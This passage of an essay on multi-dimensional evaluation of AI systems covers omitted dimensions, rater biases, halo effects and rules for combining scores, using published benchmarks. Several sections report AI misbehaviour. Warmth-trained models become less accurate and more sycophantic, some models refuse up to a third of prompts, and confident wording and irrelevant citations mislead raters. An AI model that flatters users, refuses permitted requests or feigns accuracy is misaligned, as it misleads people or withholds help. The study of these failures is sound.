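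Some scoring methods are less predictable than a weighted average. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025), a paper on multi-criteria decision analysis (the study of methods for choosing among options on several criteria), describes a type of rank reversal in which removing a criterion changes the final order even though the options do not differ on that criterion. An evaluator who uses a more elaborate method should therefore check whether such an omission changes the ranking before calling it harmless.

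Evaluators may also justify an omission by pointing out that two dimensions correlate, so that measuring one is nearly as good as measuring both. But a correlation across many systems may not hold among the few that somebody is choosing between. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, shows this for benchmarks that mainly test capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning. Wang calculated the effective number of dimensions in a set of benchmarks as

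k² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

where k is the number of benchmarks and the λs are the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation each independent pattern accounts for. The result is 1 if all the benchmarks rise and fall together and k if they are unrelated. For 295 models and twelve benchmarks it was 2.11, mainly because stronger models did better on nearly everything. For the top half of the models it was 4.80.

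Some of that increase is expected, because selecting the top half by average score removes much of the variation in general ability and leaves the specific strengths and weaknesses. But people usually choose among leading models, so the lower correlation is the relevant one. Wang also split the twelve benchmarks at random into a visible and a hidden half, and the first-placed model changed in 92 per cent of 500 trials. The top two models were only about 0.07 standardised units apart on the full set, so a small change could reorder them. The result is therefore weak evidence about comparisons between two clearly unequal systems.

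Leaving out a dimension does the most harm when improving another dimension makes it worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) produced such a trade-off experimentally. They rewrote the chatbot answers in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content, and trained five language models on the results. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user's message expressed sadness.

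The warm models' scores on MMLU, a standard test of broad knowledge, hardly changed, except for the smallest model. Their mathematics scores and their rate of refusing harmful requests also hardly changed. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' errors rose by at most 3 points and in some cases fell by as much as 13, which suggests that warmth, not the extra training, caused the warm models' additional errors. An evaluator who measured only warmth, MMLU, mathematics and refusals would have seen no sign that the warm models made more mistakes, and would probably have preferred them.

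### Three errors

Leaving out a dimension can lead an evaluator to name the wrong winner, to name the right winner but misjudge the size of its lead, or to describe a sound result too broadly.

The invented ratings can illustrate all three. "A is better overall" gets the ranking wrong. If A had scored 3.7 on both honesty and fairness, it would still have led on the average of all five dimensions, but by 0.06 points instead of 0.30, and a customer who paid extra for the larger lead would have got a fifth of it. "A is more helpful, clearer and more polite" is true whatever the honesty scores are, but "A is better aligned" goes beyond the three measured dimensions.

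An evaluator can correct an overly broad description by rewording it, but correcting a ranking or the size of a difference requires ratings of the missing dimension, or at least a good estimate of them.

The published examples below rely mostly on model judges, with people checking samples of the scores, so they are better evidence about alignment benchmarks than about human ratings. Human ratings can also differ from one dimension to another, as HUMAINE's rankings on its four dimensions did.

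### A winner that depends on one dimension

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared several ways of training a model to give answers that people prefer. They applied each method to the same small model, LLaMA-7B, and scored the results on five dimensions:

- factuality, or whether answers are correct and complete
- safety, which counts both harmful answers and needless refusals
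- conciseness, or whether an answer is at least as concise as a reference answer
- proactivity, or whether the model offers guidance or a safe alternative when it refuses a harmful request
- diversity, or how much sixteen answers to the same prompt differ

A larger model judged all of these except diversity, which was calculated from the text. Expert annotators checked 1,920 answers and agreed with the model on 98.4 per cent of safety judgements and 84.8 per cent of proactivity judgements.

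The table compares two of the methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which both learn from pairs of answers with one marked as better. PPO first trains a separate model to predict which answer is better, then trains the language model to score well with it. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. Scores are percentages, measured on prompts similar to those in training and on one set of new prompts. The last three rows are equally weighted averages added here; Janiak and colleagues do not combine the five scores.

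| | DPO, similar prompts | PPO, similar prompts | DPO, new prompts | PPO, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.5 | 77.6 | 66.2 | 58.9 |
| Safety | 96.6 | 95.9 | 91.7 | 86.2 |
| Conciseness | 43.1 | 62.1 | 25.6 | 56.1 |
| Proactivity | 94.0 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 46.1 |
| Diversity | 47.4 | 48.0 | 52.2 | 53.6 |
| **Mean of all five** | 71.5 | 70.2 | 59.8 | 60.2 |
| **Mean without proactivity** | 65.9 | 70.9 | 58.9 | 63.7 |
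| **Mean without conciseness** | 78.6 | 72.2 | 68.3 | 61.2 |

On similar prompts, DPO scores slightly higher than PPO when all five dimensions are averaged. Without proactivity, PPO leads by an average of 5 points. Because that average covers four dimensions, DPO needs a lead of more than 20 points (4 × 5) on proactivity to reverse the ranking, and its lead is 26.8 points.

On new prompts, PPO leads DPO by 0.4 points, but DPO would lead by about 7 points if conciseness were left out. Leaving out diversity would not change the winner on either set, because the two methods' diversity scores are within 1.4 points of each other.

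DPO's answers tend to be long. Janiak and colleagues link this to its low conciseness and also to its high proactivity, since a long refusal has more room for guidance. A team that left out proactivity would therefore choose PPO, while a team that left out conciseness would choose DPO, and each could cite four dimensions in support.

The leads on all five dimensions are too small to show that either method is better. The methods more plausibly have different strengths, and Janiak and colleagues likewise conclude that no method is best at everything. Equal weights are also hard to justify here because the judge scored proactivity only on harmful requests. A company whose users almost never make such requests has little reason to let proactivity count for a fifth of the result.

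### Good reasons without a workable plan

Leaving out a dimension can distort the size of a difference without changing the winner. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer's products have poisoned a river and made villagers ill. The government will ban the products in three months, the dealer's father calls any change a betrayal of the family, and rival dealers threaten a boycott if the dealer promotes a safer alternative.

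Each dilemma comes with four possible actions. For each action, human annotators listed about thirteen points that a thorough answer recommending it might make, on five dimensions: consequences, justification, risk, responsibility and feasibility. The tested model answers in its own words. Two judge models match the answer to one or more actions and count how many of the listed points it covers. A model's score is the percentage of points covered, with extra weight for the action that annotators consider closest to widely shared values.

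The models averaged 63 to 64 on justification and responsibility but only 52 to 53 on feasibility, which concerns whether the plan can work and what stands in its way. They scored lower on feasibility even though the prompt defined all five dimensions and included an instruction to discuss each one. For example, an answer can explain well why the villagers' drinking water matters more than the family business without telling the dealer how to keep the shop open after the ban.

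Leaving out feasibility would make all eight models look somewhat better. Feasibility accounts for about 19 per cent of the listed points, and removing it would raise the average score from about 60 to roughly 62. The gaps between models would probably shrink too, since Hao and colleagues found that the lower-scoring models lagged sharply on feasibility but did acceptably on justification and responsibility. GPT-5.1 had the highest average score, at 65.7, and Doubao-seed-1.6 had the lowest, at 55.3. GPT-5.1 also led on feasibility, so it would still rank first without that dimension, but its lead would probably look smaller. Readers could also make the more serious mistake of treating high justification scores as evidence that the models give usable advice.

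The gap between dimensions may simply reflect that the points listed for feasibility are harder to match than those listed for justification. This problem does not affect comparisons between models on the same list. For 500 of GPT-5.1's answers, the judges' feasibility scores correlated at 0.83 with those of human annotators, which supports the way the judges counted matches but not the choice of points on the lists. A model also gets credit for mentioning a practical obstacle, whether or not its plan would overcome it.

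Answers that the judges could not match to any of the four actions give more direct evidence. Hao and colleagues read 100 of them. In 62, the model directed the user to the police, the courts or another formal channel, and in the other 38 it offered moral principles with no workable steps. Unmatched answers made up no more than about 1.5 per cent of any model's answers.

### Consistent values and good values

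*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) measures whether models express the same view however a question is framed. It uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and beneficial part of economic development. A model is consistent if it takes the same side in both answers or stays neutral in both, and inconsistent if it argues for both sides.

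A judge model rates each pair of answers from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement, and the average becomes a score from 0 to 100. A pair counts as 100 if the model refuses both prompts and 50 if it refuses only one. Gupta and colleagues also report refusals separately and treat fewer as better.

The scoring rule makes it possible to exclude refusals from the score. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one prompt in 8.7 per cent of pairs and both prompts in 2.4 per cent, and those pairs contributed 6.7 of its 68.3 points. The remaining 88.9 per cent of pairs contributed 61.6 points, so its score on those pairs alone was about 69.3. The last column repeats this calculation for other models.

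| Model | Consistency score | Answers refused (%) | Score on pairs without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.9 | 1.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.1 | 24.5 |

The large gap between Claude and GPT models does not seem to come from refusals, which Gupta and colleagues say drive much of the variation between models, including this gap. In their figures, Sonnet 4 leads GPT-4o by about 44 points with refusals and about 45 without them. Sonnet 4 also often said that it lacked the information to answer, but this cannot explain the gap either, because its score on the remaining pairs would be at least 52 even if every pair with such an answer had scored 100. These comparisons are a little rough, because the models did not refuse the same questions and the judge missed some refusals.

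The refusal rate matters more for choosing between the two Claude models. Without it, a reader would rank Haiku 3.5 first and might not learn that it declined to answer almost a third of the time. Haiku 3.5's lead in consistency is 0.45 percentage points, while Sonnet 4 answered 23.6 percentage points more of the prompts. If a percentage point counts the same on both measures, the formula puts Haiku 3.5 ahead only when consistency carries more than 98 per cent of the weight. The consistency lead is also smaller than the change of about 2.3 points that typically occurred when the judge read the two answers in the opposite order.

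Some refusals are more helpful than others. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that Claude models refused up to seven times as often as other models in scenarios that set one value against another, but typically explained why. VAL-Bench's refusal rate does not distinguish between refusals with and without an explanation.

The benchmark also omits a more important dimension, which is whether the values are good. A model that defended sweatshops in answer to both prompts would score 100. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well while favouring values that many people consider undesirable. Yet the first version of their paper was subtitled "Measuring Value Alignment in Language Models" and said the benchmark compares how reliably models "embody human values". Even if every score is correct, that description is too broad because the scores measure only consistency.

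In January 2026 Gupta and colleagues revised the paper. They changed the subtitle to refer to belief consistency, and in the abstract they describe the benchmark as measuring "necessary conditions for value alignment". This is a better description, because a model can meet a necessary condition and still be badly aligned. Ibrahim and colleagues also made their title more cautious. They first wrote that training language models to be warm "makes them less reliable", but they published the study as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

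Even the narrower claim about consistency is open to question. A student preparing for a debate may want the strongest case for each side, and a model that supplied both would score badly on VAL-Bench. The benchmark instructs the model to answer honestly, which makes arguing both sides harder to excuse in the test. But this instruction also limits what a low score shows, because a model that contradicts itself when asked for its own beliefs may still be good at helping a student prepare for a debate.

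## Asking raters for one overall judgement or a rating on each dimension

In the comparisons above, researchers named the dimensions, so a reader could look for gaps in the list. An evaluator who instead asks raters which answer is better overall leaves the choice of dimensions to them. Raters care about some qualities more than others and overlook some entirely, even though the question excludes none. Asking about each dimension separately shows readers which dimensions were selected and lets the analyst set the weights, though raters can still misjudge a quality that the question names.

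### What raters reward when they choose the criteria

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of what goes into an overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, overstepping what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important.

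Hosking and colleagues then estimated how many points each error costs:

overall score = b₀ − b₁e₁ − b₂e₂ − … − b₁₀e₁₀

Each e records whether raters marked that error, and each b is the amount that error deducts from the score. Lasso regression estimates the deductions by fitting them to the scores while keeping them small, and it sets a deduction to zero if the error explains too little. Six of the ten errors had a deduction above zero. Refusal had by far the largest, while those for factual errors and misrepresentations of the request were much smaller.

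The raters who gave overall scores may have penalised factual errors lightly because they didn't notice them, not because they care little about truth. Refusals are obvious, but facts take work to check. Even the crowdworkers who were looking for errors agreed less about facts (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Unreliable error labels also make the estimated effect of factual errors on overall scores too small. The estimates of zero are even less informative. Harmful content had an estimated effect of zero, but it appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the texts, and Lasso readily drops rare errors.

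Correctness seems to matter more to raters when mistakes are easier to spot. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied people's votes on answers to mathematical and logical questions. Language models scored the answers on twelve attributes, and three of the authors scored a sample. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of the votes. Plausibility here means sounding right whether or not the answer is true, so even on these questions voters may have rewarded the appearance of correctness as well as correctness itself.

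An evaluator might try to find out how raters weigh the dimensions by asking what matters to them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this on an existing dataset in which 1,396 people stated how important seven qualities were and then rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher, although the survey did not ask about length. Participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, but cautious phrases in an answer made almost no difference to its rating.

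Cautious phrases also had almost no relation to how safe participants thought an answer was, which weakens that contrast as evidence against stated priorities. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to models with a reputation for it. Stated priorities are therefore somewhat related to overall ratings, but they miss influences such as length. The researchers also could not work out an individual's weights from their ratings. Most participants had only about six conversations, and estimates from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at 0.02.

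### Confident wording hides factual errors

Asking raters directly about facts can fail to solve this problem, as Hosking and colleagues showed in a further experiment. They gave models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked the 1,500 resulting answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them. The table shows how many answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

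| Style of answer | Crowdworkers (%) | Researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No style instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the styles in opposite orders. An evaluator who relied on the crowdworkers would have reported that the assertive answers were the most accurate, although the researchers found errors in about a quarter of them.

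The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between their 12.5 and 24.6 per cent could be chance. They also knew their own hypothesis and describe their ratings as not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent for assertive answers is too large for chance, and it would take a great deal of bias to produce it. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically took less than three minutes to check both answers for every type of error.

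Overall quality scores had the same weakness. They correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, though the correlation alone does not establish whether assertiveness raised the scores or better answers sounded more assertive.

These models date from 2023, and later ones make different mistakes. The closest parallel on newer systems is *Search Arena* (2025), which analyses people's votes between models that search the web and cite what they find. Citations that supported the model's claim raised its chance of winning, with a coefficient of 0.29, but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much, with a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters had to open a source to discover that it was irrelevant, and most probably didn't. Confident wording and a row of citations both look like signs of accuracy, and models can easily produce both.

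### When an overall comparison works better

Good evidence also supports overall judgements. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness. For some tasks a lawyer picked the better of two answers, and for others the lawyer scored each answer against detailed criteria written by legal experts.

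Overall comparisons recovered the intended order far better than scores on the criteria. When pooled across lawyers, the comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 means an identical order, while the scores had 0.150. The gap was smaller for individual judgements. Lawyers preferred the intended better answer 66.9 per cent of the time when comparing, and their scores favoured it 54.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Comparing was also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for scoring.

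One reason is that about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion were ties. Another is that better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons in which they had reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that length is associated with about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. Some of this association may be legitimate, since a legal analysis that covers more exceptions is usually both longer and better.

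The design also suited overall judgements. The instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, so a lawyer who noticed only depth would still have picked the answer that was meant to be more precise and complete. But alignment evaluators often have to compare a warmer system with a more accurate one. An overall preference then reflects how raters weigh the two qualities, and it can't support a claim about accuracy. Yang and colleagues make the related point that criteria can show why one answer is better.

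### A dimension that raters could not judge

Petrova and colleagues asked for both kinds of judgement in HUMAINE, and the overall ranking hid differences in how models ranked on the named dimensions. Magistral Medium ranged from second to twelfth depending on the dimension, and xAI's Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on both fluidity and communication style. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, led on every dimension according to the paper's results section, but the discussion section puts a DeepSeek model first on communication style.

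Raters declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65 per cent of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10 per cent. In at least 55 per cent of comparisons, then, they chose an overall winner despite seeing no difference in trust, ethics and safety, so something else must have decided the result. Reading the overall ranking as a verdict on all four dimensions would greatly overstate the influence of trust, ethics and safety.

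Petrova and colleagues suggested that the ties arise either because the models are alike or because ordinary conversation doesn't bring these qualities out. If the models were alike, they should also look alike in tests that put these qualities under pressure, but models differ widely in such tests, for example in their refusal rates on VAL-Bench. The VAL-Bench comparison covers other models and a narrower quality, so it makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

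*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that ordinary conversations offer little to judge. It includes a fact-check of 50 conversations between people and language models. Most were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals, and only 12 of the responses made factual claims. Nine of those 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. A third possible cause of ties is therefore that a model fails and the rater doesn't notice.

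HUMAINE's public data would allow a better test of whether lack of opportunity explains the ties. About 13 per cent of its conversations (roughly 3,100) were about health, where a model can easily give unsafe advice. If the explanation is right, raters should have declared fewer ties in those conversations than in ones about sport. A stronger test would give the same models prompts on which a careless system is likely to fail, and have the answers judged by raters who can recognise the failure. If those raters still saw no difference, the models would probably be alike. For now, lack of opportunity looks like the better explanation, though probably not the only one. HUMAINE measured trust, ethics and safety poorly even though it listed them as a dimension and asked every rater about it.

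The researchers work at Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so benefits if AI companies decide they need large human panels. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's case for such panels, but less of a reason to doubt the tie rate, which exposes a weakness in the researchers' own method.

### How one rating spills over into another

Asking raters to score each dimension separately does not guarantee that the scores are independent. Psychologists have known since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920 that a general impression of someone affects ratings of their specific traits, which they call the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect with AI when they showed some raters answers that the same model had written for different prompts. These answers were off topic but should have been no less accurate than the model's others, and raters were told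 to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. They did not report more repetition or refusals, perhaps because those are easy to see. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly decided an answer was bad and then expected it to contain errors.

Spillover makes it harder to use pilot ratings to shorten a list of values. In HUMAINE's pilot, Petrova and colleagues found that ratings of the items within each of their four dimensions rose and fell together very closely. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency whose maximum is 1, was between 0.89 and 0.97. They concluded that people don't make fine distinctions between many of the qualities. But participants who gave a meal plan high marks for everything because they liked it would produce the same pattern. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, average ratings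 of 21 models on seven qualities correlated at 0.92. This could mean that good models are good on all seven qualities, or that people who like a model rate it highly on all of them.

Before merging two dimensions, an evaluator can test whether raters can tell them apart by writing a few answers that are clearly good on one and bad on the other, such as a fair answer that contains a lie. If raters score the dimensions differently on these answers, the correlation in the pilot came from the tasks or from spillover.

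Raters can keep some qualities separate without help. In the study by Ali and colleagues, 20.8 per cent of the answers that people rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic. The qualities were probably easier to tell apart there than in everyday conversation, because the prompts were about gender, some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the model had no safety filtering.

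Answering specific questions first can also affect a rater's overall judgement. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked for errors and from people who had not. The scores from those who had checked correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error. Raters learn from a list of dimensions what to care about, so an overall score given at the end of the list no longer shows what they would have cared about without it.

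### The same word, different readings

Raters may also disagree about what a dimension means. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated how well AI assistants support human agency, meaning people's control over their own choices. Each worker agreed with the average of the others at a level of only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. The workers had instructions similar to those for the model judges, so vague wording may not be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that workers lacked time or knowledge.

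Ali and colleagues gave their participants a definition of each dimension, but in about 85 per cent of cases the people rating the same answer still chose different points on the five-point scale. This sounds worse than it is, since even a difference of one point counts, and three people choosing at random would differ 96 per cent of the time. The differences between groups are more informative, because they changed with the dimension:

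| Dimension | Statistically significant differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men gave ratings 18% lower than women |
| Stereotypical bias | Men gave ratings 20.9% lower than women |
| Helpfulness | People aged 51 to 60 gave ratings 40.6% lower than those aged 18 to 30 |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives gave ratings 27.9% higher than liberals, and Black participants 58% higher than White participants |
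| Emotional awareness | Conservatives gave ratings 27% higher than liberals, and Black participants 44% higher than White participants |

A single overall score could hide these differences, or show a difference without indicating which quality caused it. The table doesn't show why the differences exist, either. Men and women may define "toxic" differently, or share a definition but notice different things.

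These differences don't necessarily change which system scores better. All the answers came from one model, so the study shows that some groups give higher ratings, not that they prefer different systems. If men rate every answer as slightly less toxic than women do, the gap between two systems stays the same as long as the same people rate both. But if mostly men rated system A and mostly women rated system B, A could look less toxic for that reason alone. If a developer promises to keep toxicity below a fixed level, the choice of raters also affects whether the system passes.

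### Designing the questions

An evaluator can reduce most of these problems. Each dimension needs prompts on which a system could plausibly fail, such as the urgent cases that the health service wrote for its chatbots. Offering raters "I could not judge this" as well as "tie" also helps. Raters in the dataset that Chen and colleagues used could select "not applicable" when they rated the answers they had chosen. After conversations on topics of their own choice, they selected it 21 per cent of the time when asked whether the answer reflected their values. HUMAINE's raters had no such option, so its ties include both answers that raters found equally good and answers that they couldn't judge. If many raters in a pilot say that they can't judge a dimension, the evaluator can change the prompts before the main study.

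Judging factual accuracy usually requires expert raters. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), people who rated health chatbots said accuracy was hard to judge, but they were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. The risk of error is especially high when questions involve common misconceptions. In one experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants agreed with a model's wrong answers 78.2 per cent of the time and with its right answers 67.2 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so this is close to a worst case, but tests of honesty often include such questions.

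Surface features seem to influence experts less. The researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025), a comparison of models that answer scientific questions, preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length influenced them less than half as much as it influenced Search Arena's voters, with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.33. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, made by 102 researchers. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8. The two sites also had different questions, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

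Experts also make mistakes, particularly when tired. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a way to measure how often, by hiding claims with known answers among those that experts are checking. Some of the hidden claims were real sentences with an inserted error, and others were true claims with a clear source. Evaluators who do this can report how often raters caught the planted errors, which is better evidence of a factuality score's reliability than the raters' qualifications are.

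Using separate raters for each dimension stops a low mark for politeness from lowering the same person's mark for honesty, though a confident tone can still impress a rater who judges only honesty. It also takes more time, because each group has to read the conversations. In the earlier example of 400 conversations with three raters each, rating five dimensions took 93 hours, but using a different group for each dimension would take about 333. Having experts rate factual accuracy and one group of users rate the remaining dimensions would take less time. In either case, each rater should see both systems.

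An overall question is still worth asking, as a check for dimensions that the designer missed. To avoid influencing the answers, the evaluator can put it to a separate group or ask it before any of the others. The evaluator then fits a formula that predicts the overall score from the named dimensions, and looks at what is left over:

unexplained part = overall score − (b₀ + b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅)

Each d is the rating on one dimension, and each b is estimated from the data. If one system's unexplained part is well above zero on average, raters like something about it that the five dimensions don't cover. With pairwise choices, the evaluator can count how often raters judge two systems tied on every named dimension but still choose an overall winner.

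Comments can help identify the missing quality. Chen and colleagues found that people whose comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in other conversations. But the reasons people gave for particular choices had very little connection with measurable features of the answers, so comments are better used to suggest qualities to investigate than to explain those choices.

Suppose that chatbot A leads on all five of the health service's dimensions, but patients prefer B overall. Their comments suggest that B is warmer, but its answers are also 40 per cent longer. The evaluator can shorten B's answers without changing their content or tone and ask new patients to compare the chatbots again. If the preference for B disappears, length was probably responsible, and the health service can disregard the original preference. If it persists, warmth is the more likely explanation, and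 the service has to decide whether to add warmth to its dimensions or limit its claim to safety and honesty.

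## Weighting the dimensions and testing whether the conclusion depends on them

If the health service adds warmth to its five dimensions, it also has to decide how much weight to give warmth relative to accuracy. Anyone who names a single winner makes such a choice, even if they only take an average without discussing weights. They can test how much the choice matters by recomputing the result with different weights, dimensions and rules for combining them.

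### Five ways to combine ratings

The invented systems A and B from earlier show how much the rules' results can differ. On a scale from 1 to 5, A leads by 0.4 points on helpfulness, 0.2 on clarity and 0.3 on politeness, while B leads by 1.0 on honesty and 0.8 on fairness.

| Rule | A | B | Winner | Assumption about trading one value for another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.82 | 4.00 | B | A point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else |
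| Geometric mean | 3.77 | 4.00 | B | Percentage gains make up for percentage losses, so low scores cost more |
| Minimum | 3.0 | 4.0 | B | Nothing makes up for the worst score |
| Majority of dimensions | 3 wins | 2 wins | A | Each dimension has one vote, however large the gap |
| No single score | – | – | None | Readers decide for themselves |

Using the mean assumes that a rise from 1 to 2 is worth the same as a rise from 4 to 5. That assumption is doubtful if a 1 on honesty means that the system lies constantly.

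The *geometric mean* multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. A rise in politeness from 3 to 4 cancels a fall in honesty from 4 to 3, but politeness has to double to cancel a fall in honesty from 2 to 1.

Combining scores with a geometric mean only makes sense if zero means a complete absence of the quality, which is seldom true of rating scales. Suppose one system scores 5 and 1 on two dimensions rated from 1 to 5, and another scores 2 on both. Their geometric means are 2.24 and 2, so the first system ranks higher. If the same five answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the geometric means would be 0 and 1, and the second system would rank higher.

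Using the *minimum* score suits cases where one serious failure makes a system unusable. But it ignores every score except the worst, so a system that scores 3.1 throughout ranks above one that scores 3.0 on politeness and 5 on everything else. A more sensible version sets a floor only for the dimensions where failure is unacceptable, such as urgent referral for the health service, and averages the rest.

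The *majority of dimensions* rule puts A ahead because A wins three dimensions by small margins, while B wins two by large ones. The rule is useful when scores have no common scale, for example when an evaluator has to combine seconds, percentages and ratings. When scores share a scale, the rule ignores the size of the differences, which changes the winner here.

An evaluator can also report the five scores without combining them. Readers then don't have to accept the evaluator's weights, and the evaluator can still call one system better overall if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Neither A nor B meets that standard. A buyer who needs one system still has to weigh the dimensions, and will probably do it less carefully than the evaluator would.

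### When a majority gives a consistent ranking

With three or more systems, majorities can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from a benchmark of exam questions that also records how long each model takes and how much it writes. These are the results for formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
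| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one of the others on two of the three measures and loses to the other on two, so no ranking of the models is consistent with all three comparisons.

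The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always avoid trouble of this sort. Arrow asked for a rule that turns every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking and meets three further conditions:

- If every criterion puts one option above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single criterion always decides the result.
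- The order of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

No such rule exists for every possible set of rankings, but an evaluator only needs one that works for the sets that real criteria produce. Gordienko and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking, and tested how often these patterns occur. One is *single-peakedness*, which means that the models can be arranged on a single line so that each criterion's ranking peaks at one model and falls with distance on either side. On the questions about human ageing, for example, a preview version of GPT-4 was the most accurate and GPT-3.5 the fastest, while the standard GPT-4 gave the shortest answers and came between them on accuracy and speed. A different model ranks first on each criterion, but the majority ranking is still consistent and puts the standard GPT-4, the model in the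 middle of the line, first.

The other two patterns involve more agreement. In the first, any set of the models contains a group that every criterion ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest. In the second, any two criteria order at most one pair of models differently. The first pattern, like single-peakedness, guarantees a consistent ranking only when the number of criteria is odd.

Gordienko and colleagues combined accuracy, time and length for 83 sets of models in each of 57 subjects. The majority ranking was consistent in 3,825 of the 4,731 cases, or 81 per cent. One of the three patterns that guarantee consistency was present in 3,081 of them, so the majorities were often consistent without that guarantee. In 3,965 cases one model beat every other, which is enough for choosing a single model.

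The 81 per cent is not a forecast for evaluations of values, because the same models and subjects recur in many of the cases, and speed and length are not values in the way honesty is. The rate also varies with the subject matter. In a comparison of older machine-learning programs on accuracy and two kinds of running time, majorities were consistent on only 40 of 80 datasets.

An evaluator can check whether the majorities conflict. If they do, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a system that beats every other system. If there is none, they recommend reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. Of the 40 datasets without a consistent ranking, 21 had a single system that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

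Averaging each system's ranks always produces a ranking, but that ranking can depend on which other systems the evaluator included. In a test on the subject of world history, Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2 to a list of 15 models. Llama 2 was less accurate than any of them, but adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously beaten. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

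### Near-duplicate dimensions add hidden weight

Majority rankings are most consistent when the criteria measure nearly the same thing. The exam benchmark has four measures of accuracy, which differ mainly in how much stray text or formatting they allow. With two of these and one measure of efficiency, the majority ranking was consistent in 99.94 per cent of cases, compared with 80.84 per cent with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The higher figure is less reassuring than it looks because two accuracy measures that agree outvote time or length, so efficiency barely affects the ranking.

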